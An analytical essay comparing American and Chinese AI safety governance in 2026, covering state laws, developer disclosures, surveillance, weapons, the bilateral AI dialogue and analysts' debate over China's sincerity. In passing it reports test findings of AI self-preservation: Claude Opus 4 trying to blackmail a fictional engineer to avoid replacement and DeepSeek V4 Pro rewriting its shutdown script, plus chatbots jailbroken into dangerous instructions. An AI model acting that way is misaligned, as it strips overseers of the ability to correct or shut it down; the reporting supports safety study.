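The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from state governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it covers include a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. No binding Chinese rule on AI refers to loss of control so directly.

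New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a news site, it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits begin only in 2028.

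California's law works mainly through disclosure. A company must publish its limits and can be penalized for ignoring them, but the law does not set a level of danger at which every company must stop. China's regulator, by contrast, can keep a service off the market, but the country has hardly any binding standard for dangerous abilities.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law is therefore no evidence that the federal government takes catastrophic risk seriously, and could even suggest that it doesn't.

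### Developers and public testing

American developers do more than federal law requires. The leading ones publish safety frameworks and long reports on what their models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others gained similar hacking abilities. Z.ai made a similar choice when it delayed the GLM-5.3 weights. However, publishing test results is far more common among the leading American developers than among Chinese companies.

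The American record is uneven, however. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report and did not publish one until weeks later. In the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned a C+, while xAI and Meta scored about as low as the Chinese companies.

Unlike China, the United States has a national government body, CAISI, that publishes detailed tests of frontier models' dangerous abilities. Its most detailed public results are about Chinese models, and its access to unreleased American models has depended largely on companies' consent. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in spring 2026 that everything the companies had done with the government was voluntary. A month later, the Commerce Department showed that it could also compel companies.

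### Surveillance and weapons

American officials have long criticised Chinese surveillance, so it is fair to hold them to their own standard. Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. According to a Homeland Security document that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. The app fails the rights-based test, as a Chinese police camera does, because the person being scanned has no say.

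The two countries differ in what people can do after police use of AI harms them. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match. Residents of Xinjiang have no such recourse. The United States also has no known programme on the scale of Xinjiang's, which links software alerts to mass detention.

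The United States takes a more permissive position on autonomous weapons than China does, and its position probably matches its military's conduct more closely than China's does. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It bans no type of weapon, though some need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The United States votes against UN resolutions that could lead to a treaty, while China abstains or proposes a ban too narrow to affect its plans.

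A dispute in February 2026 showed that the Pentagon did not want outsiders to limit its use of AI. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Officials said they had no plans for either use, and the dispute does not prove that they did.

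### The two records side by side

| Test | China | United States | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Xi asks all countries to keep AI under human control | Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation" | None yet, but China promises more |
| Binding rules | Public services must pass tests that mainly cover content | California requires safety frameworks and incident reports | China |
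| Stopping a model | No publicly known case over frontier risk | Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days | China |
| Government testing | Institutes test for loss of control but cannot block a release | CAISI publishes tests, but its access is largely voluntary | Similar |
| Developers' practice | Nine companies gave timely safety results for 9 of 857 releases | Leading companies publish frameworks and results, others lag | China |
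| Surveillance | Police are exempt from most rules on consent | Immigration agents scan faces without consent, but courts can intervene | China |
| Autonomous weapons | Proposes a ban that would cover almost nothing useful | Opposes a treaty and allows such weapons after review | China, slightly |

On frontier models, Xi's statements go further than China's binding rules, while Washington has done more since June 2026 than Trump's speeches suggest. Under Biden, the American government, like China's, said more than it required. On surveillance, American officials promote a standard abroad that their own agents do not meet at home.

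### Governments, companies or countries

The answer depends on who counts as "the United States". Between the two national governments alone, the gap is wider in China, but the American government looks worse in its intentions. Beijing has told its officials to build an oversight system, though progress has been slow. Washington removed one of its few binding requirements, then improvised when officials became alarmed about a model. A foreign government choosing a partner might reasonably prefer slow progress towards a stated goal to a policy that can change suddenly.

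Comparing companies favours the United States, at least among the leaders. But American developers have made more specific promises, so they have more to break. This affects what a gap between words and practice means, because a company that never published a red line cannot publicly break its word by moving it.

The United States does best in a comparison of whole countries, because California's law and the developers' own safeguards then count alongside federal policy. But when a California law conflicts with a Trump speech, two opponents are disagreeing, and their disagreement is not evidence of whether either is sincere. The same caution applies to differences between China's agencies, though the Party can overrule those agencies, while an American president cannot simply order California to repeal a law.

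### Who gets to see the failures

American failures are easier to find than Chinese ones. Williams's arrest became widely known through a New York Times report and a formal complaint to the Detroit police. Both sides of the Pentagon dispute made public statements, and journalists revealed the face scanning app. American developers also disclose problems with their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test where it faced replacement. DeepSeek paid for a test that Concordia AI could publish, which is the only reason outsiders know that DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script.

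Counting scandals would therefore make the more open country look worse. Secrecy can also hide good conduct, since a Chinese regulator might delay a dangerous model without telling anyone. The size of this effect is easiest to see with **invented numbers**. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that each government has quietly or openly stopped a dangerous model. An American case would become public with probability 0.9 and a Chinese one with probability 0.3. If no case is known, the estimate for each country becomes:

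United States: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

China: (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

The same silence is therefore much weaker evidence against China. It also leaves outsiders little reason to give China credit, because a claim nobody can check should not raise their confidence much.

The US government has also become harder to observe. The Information reported in early November 2026 that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework. The US government's request that OpenAI limit a release looks much like a phone call a Chinese official might make, although the US request became public.

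### Geneva and the freeze

The talks between the two governments test both sides' promises to cooperate. The governments first met on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly diplomats. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls. According to Geopolitechs, the meeting produced no joint statement or shared project.

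Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of US–China talks on AI modest. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024 was the only concrete result for almost two years. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president.

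The freeze in the dialogue counts mainly against Washington. A former American official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but "they didn't seem particularly interested". Chinese experts called for reviving it in early 2026, including Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. But they were not speaking for the government, and China's choice of delegation in Geneva suggests that it cared more about stabilising relations than about technical results.

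### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The release of Mythos alarmed both governments and helped restart the talks. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, he and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks.

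China would lose more than the United States if Bessent achieved his aim, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging test methods and incident reports, but warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defined. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a way to report incidents. Xiao feared that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

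The talks began about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the dialogue within a round of trade negotiations. China accepted the alert system within days, although it had complained about chip controls in Geneva and got no concession on them. That is a sign of good faith, but a modest one, because China also benefits from a channel for warnings.

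The two governments separately announced the result of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with a next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts include the channel for incidents. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should remain the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

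An alert channel needs rules about what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November round define serious risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information. It also proposed consequences for a side that failed to report. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

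Either government might learn of an incident too late to warn the other. Under California's law, companies report incidents to a state agency, while China's guide to AI emergencies only recommends reporting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

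Each side also continued to doubt the other. On 12 November an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Bessent's claim that the leaders also agreed on military AI is less sweeping than the headlines. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to attack a single vehicle without human approval. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

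On 24 November a Caixin commentary still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. As of early December, there was no public evidence that the round had taken place, or that either government had named anyone to run the alert channel or defined what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

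## Why do Western analysts disagree about China's sincerity?

Most Western analysts accept that China's binding AI rules prioritize control of political content and that its government puts growth ahead of reducing risk. They disagree about whether scientists or Party leaders speak for China, what *anquan* (which can mean "safety" or "security") covers, and how much weight to give official texts. They also use different standards, with some judging China by how far it has moved since 2020 and others by what it has yet to do.

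### Concern that grows from a low base

In August 2024 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made the best-known case that China's position was changing, arguing that concern about catastrophic risk had begun among the country's elite scientists and was gaining traction among top policymakers. In October 2023 Andrew Yao had joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other Turing Award winners, in a paper calling on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Yao and the head of Zhipu signed a statement in Beijing on red lines for frontier AI. The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety followed in July.

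This order of events is consistent with scientists having influenced the Party, but doesn't prove that they did, since ChatGPT could have alarmed both groups separately. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Wen Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety.

In October 2025, Sheehan and Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, concluded that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. They also wrote that China still put development ahead of risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

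In May 2026 Sheehan described the Chinese government as undecided about AI safety. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he had asked people involved in TC260's 2025 framework what its new passages on safety meant. They told him safety was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Their uncertainty is more believable than a confident slogan would have been, though people who talk to a foreign researcher may care more about safety than their colleagues do.

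Sheehan also thinks content rules dominate partly because they came first. In his account, China is treating AI as it treated the internet, in three stages that he calls "control, harness, govern". From 2021 to 2023 regulators dealt with AI's effects on public speech. They then encouraged industry to adopt it, and in 2026 they began to deal with its wider effects on society, starting with AI companions. If he is right, rules on catastrophic risk could still follow, but the third stage could also cover only addiction and jobs.

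### Serious people with little power

Karson Elmgren, Singer and Oliver Guest, who studied CnAISDA, asked in AI Frontiers whether it signalled a national commitment or was mostly talk. They found that its leaders included some of the most eminent people in Chinese AI policy, but that it had taken little substantive action against potentially global risks. They warned against mistaking progress for a high level of concern. They said CnAISDA's "truest test" is whether it can help move the whole Chinese system from speaking about frontier risks to reducing them.

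Singer helped write both this assessment and the more hopeful one with Sheehan. The two are compatible because TC260 can describe loss of control in more detail every year while nobody has the power to act on what it writes.

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, reaches a similar conclusion from a security perspective in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). In Lee's view, Chinese officials argue about control versus speed, rather than safety versus speed as Americans do. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, want control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. The people most worried about frontier risk, at Shanghai AI Lab and in universities, have much less authority than either side. Lee admits that the camps overlap, since the CAC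 supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework.

Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use fake audio and video to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information, but did not propose slowing AI down. However, a minister of state security could be expected to start with political security, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole government's.

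### One word, two aims

Alex Colville's July 2025 article for the China Media Project is the most direct attack on the idea that Chinese and Western views are converging. He named Sheehan, Singer, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had found a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in their safety pledges. Colville argued that the Party's goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that much of what the Party calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. He cited the chatbots' evasive answers about Uyghur culture as evidence.

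Colville also pointed out that two scientists who co-wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan had contributed to the standard that puts political content first. He sees this as some evidence that the standard reflects how China mainly understands safety. But a scientist can help write censorship rules and also worry about catastrophic risk, and one who refused to work on those rules in China might lose any chance to influence policy on catastrophic risk.

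Colville and Sheehan disagree less than this exchange suggests. Colville thinks scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risk. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), his September 2024 interview with Sheehan, says in its introduction that Chinese attitudes might be at a turning point.

Daniel Remler of the security think tank CNAS makes a harsher version of the argument. He writes that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined for foreign audiences, which hides the term's authoritarian meaning in China. As evidence of that meaning, he cites TC260's 2025 framework, which lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. Sheehan and Singer read the same framework and emphasised its passages on weapons and loss of control. Both sides quote it accurately. The framework covers nearly 30 risks but doesn't make clear which the Party cares about most, so it can support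 either view.

The charge of concealment is weaker, because TC260 published an official English translation of that framework, where any foreign reader could find the phrase about social order.

Even if the political reading is right, Chinese leaders may sincerely fear losing control of AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A Party with that priority would have its own reason to fear a system that nobody could control. Sheehan and Singer make the same connection, writing that AI might escape human control, and "therefore the party's".

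### A bid for influence

In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville argued that people should expect "China first, not safety first". He was answering a *Nature* commentary that urged other governments to join WAICO because China led the world in AI governance. Colville cited the State Council's 2017 plan, which he says treated higher international standing as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and growth. He expected China to use WAICO to export its technology and rules, as it had used international bodies in earlier initiatives.

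He also tested two leading Chinese chatbots, and both gave dangerous instructions after a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. This is a fair objection to the claim that China leads on safety, but it doesn't show that the government is insincere, since companies can be careless even when their government is sincere.

Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that observers see WAICO as a deliberate attempt to build a separate, China-led track for AI governance, but that China has also taken part in Western-led safety efforts, including the Bletchley Declaration. China would have had less reason to join those efforts if it only wanted its own forum.

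The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI gave the sceptics new evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a worldwide "pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. According to Lee, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". China's government had called for human control of AI for three years, but it rejected a proposal that would have required it to give something up.

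Another plausible explanation is that China rejected the proposal for competitive reasons. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Even a government that feared catastrophe might have refused a pause that was proposed by a leading competitor and would have kept it behind.

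Chinese observers have similar doubts about American sincerity. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some of them think the United States would first strengthen its rules at home if it were truly worried. Others think Washington tends to negotiate when its technological lead is small and rely on pressure when it is large. Western sceptics likewise judge China by its rules at home and what it stands to gain.

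### The case for promising signals

The July 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most hopeful document in this debate. It lists 12 "Promising Signals". Seven are statements or agreements by the Chinese government, and the other five come from CnAISDA or individual scholars. None of the 12 is a rule, a budget or a delayed release. MIRI's October update added a thirteenth, TC260's warning that AI may improve itself faster than people expect.

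The Chinese scholars in the memo are much more alarmed than the officials. Yi Zeng says that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and he speaks of extinction. None of the officials goes that far. A reader who treats all of these statements as China's position will therefore think the government is more frightened than its officials' statements show.

MIRI claims only that China has signalled a willingness to engage and a desire to coordinate, not that China is sincere about AI safety. This claim is well supported, since China has repeatedly asked for talks and joined them. But a government could want an agreement because it fears AI or because it wants to restrain a stronger rival.

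A month after the update, the Party's own press moved closer to the scholars' view. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion", after which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing AI development. Still, *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members, so the warning is unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners.

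### Four specialists and one speech

After Xi's Shanghai keynote in July 2026, DigiChina asked several specialists what it meant. Their answers differ mostly because they were answering different questions.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies focused on Xi's vocabulary. She doubted that Chinese leaders worry about AI systems with goals of their own. Four months later, the *Qiushi* article described that worry directly, so her doubt now looks weaker for the Party press, though not for Xi himself. She suggested watching whether the speech led to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of industry.

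Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China saw WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI. She argued that Xi was betting that governments would welcome an alternative if they could not afford the best American models and disliked following other people's rules. But she also thought that safety and regulation had become much more important inside the Chinese government. An analyst can therefore accept the commercial explanation without dismissing the safety concerns.

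Johanna Costigan of DigiChina wrote that policymakers in Washington would dismiss Xi's lines about respecting other cultures, but that they weren't his audience. She then applied his principle to Taiwan, which is building a language model with local data and traditional Chinese characters so that it depends less on China. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project. Her example concerns political promises, so it is weak evidence about China's sincerity on biological weapons or loss of control.

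Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributed the timing of Xi's remarks about risk to the progress of Chinese models, which gives Beijing more to worry about and more to sell. She also noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

### Where the disagreements come from

MIRI and Remler reach opposite conclusions partly because both treat China as a single actor. MIRI presents independent-minded scientists alongside Xi, which makes the scientists' fears look like the state's. Remler argues that any Chinese company can become an instrument of state power, so a flawed model looks like a product of the Party. Elmgren, Singer and Guest, like Lee, distinguish between groups within China and find sincere people whose views the state does not have to follow. That approach fits the evidence better, although Xi could end many of the disagreements between agencies.

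Even analysts who agree on what safety means disagree about which dangers worry the Party. In the May 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan offered what he called a "half-baked take" on why Chinese officials had worried less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He suggested that Americans see themselves as a target for foreign terrorists, while Chinese leaders mainly fear the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council, disagreed, saying he could think of no government more absorbed in planning for the worst. He thought Chinese officials had worried less because they doubted that AI added much to existing dangers, and that they might be changing their minds.

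If Gewirtz is right, official concern should rise as models improve, but if Sheehan is right, concern could stay low however capable the models become. The public warnings in autumn 2026 about AI and biological risk slightly favour Gewirtz's explanation, though no binding rule has followed.

Chinese leaders may also trust their own power to stop a rogue AI. A New York Times report, republished by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), describes how Beijing might respond to one by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. That might work against a model in a Chinese data centre, but it would not stop copies of an open-weight model on foreign computers. A leader who overlooked this difference could sincerely want to keep AI under control and still underestimate the danger.

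Analysts also disagree about how much weight to give official documents. Sheehan and Singer treat a nonbinding framework as a possible early draft of a rule, because earlier frameworks led to standards. Colville prefers to test what a chatbot will say. Reading frameworks can reveal a change before it reaches products, but analysts may give China credit for rules it never adopts. Testing chatbots avoids that mistake but can't show what regulators are preparing.

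Finally, each side's view of China's sincerity fits the policy it favors. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release, and monthly meetings with allies about Chinese AI. MIRI fears human extinction from AI and wants a global limit on the technology. The limit would need China's participation, so China's willingness would help MIRI's cause. Singer (2026) argued before the Beijing summit that 2026 was a much better time than 2024 for talks between the United States and China.

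*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes the policy that depends least on China being sincere. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for its own reasons and shares some testing methods. Sheehan argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Talks would also let American experts judge whether Chinese officials had thought seriously about a danger. He would have the United States walk away if China only wanted to trade safety promises for chips.

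The policy an analyst prefers affects whether they try harder to avoid missing a willing partner or trusting a dishonest one, but it doesn't make their analysis wrong.

### How the predictions turned out

Some of these analysts made forecasts that later events can check. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, August 2024 | Safety work would probably grow alongside the push to catch up in AI | True: safety papers almost quadrupled in two years, and TC260 published three frameworks |
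| Sheehan, August 2024 | A binding international agreement on frontier AI was a long shot | True so far |
| Sheehan and Singer, October 2025 | China would probably turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States | Not yet for catastrophic risk, where California acted first |
| Colville, late 2025 | China could not reverse its support for open source | Mostly true of the government, but Z.ai delayed one release and DeepSeek set conditions for future ones |
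| Sheehan, May 2026 | The two governments were unlikely to agree on a hotline and use it at once when something went wrong | They agreed on a channel in September, but nobody is publicly known to run it |
| Schaefer, July 2026 | China would soon test models' capabilities more before release and tighten the rules on releases | Partly true: a draft restricts some exports, but no known rule requires such tests |

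In 2024 Sheehan also named signs that would show how serious China was about AI safety, without predicting that they would appear. One was a new or stronger institution for frontier safety. CnAISDA followed six months later, but without the power to demand a model for testing. In mid-2026 Asia Society found that Beijing still lacked "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Another sign was a regulation requiring developers to test for certain extreme risks, perhaps with methods from state-backed laboratories. The laboratories now have methods, but no such regulation is publicly known.

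Sheehan's main claim, that Chinese views were changing quickly, has held up well for what Chinese institutions write and study, but much less well for what they require. Colville's 2025 doubts about enforcement still look sound, but his focus on political content would not have led a reader to expect *Qiushi* to warn about human survival.

### What should change their minds

The first section set out four explanations of China's record: sincere concern about catastrophic risk, a search for standing and markets, a different definition of safety, and agencies with different aims. Most analysts combine two of them. Sheehan, Colville and the AI Frontiers writers have said what kind of evidence they would look for. The tests for the other analysts' views follow from their arguments.

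| Position | Closest explanation | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Singer | Growing sincerity, with agencies still undecided | Years pass without a binding standard on weapons or loss of control, or officials discuss safety only in exchange for chips |
| Elmgren, Singer and Guest | Different aims, with the safety experts in a weak position | CnAISDA or one of its members gains the power to test models and hold them back |
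| Colville | A different meaning of safety, combined with a search for standing | Regulators restrict a popular open model because it could help someone cause mass harm |
| Remler | Political control at home and influence abroad | China lets outsiders test a frontier model and acts on a finding that has no political content |
| Lee | Different aims, with control and speed ahead of frontier safety | The frontier-risk experts win a public dispute with the security or economic ministries |
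| Schaefer | Standing and markets, with a real interest in stability | China accepts a safety rule that costs its companies many foreign customers |
| MIRI | Sincere concern, or at least a willingness to coordinate | China refuses a specific, verifiable limit that would bind both countries equally |

Remler's position is the hardest to refute because he derives it largely from the nature of the Party. If Beijing blocked a dangerous model, he could call that political control too. MIRI's position has the opposite weakness. If Beijing politely rejected a proposal but offered more talks, MIRI could count the offer as another promising signal.
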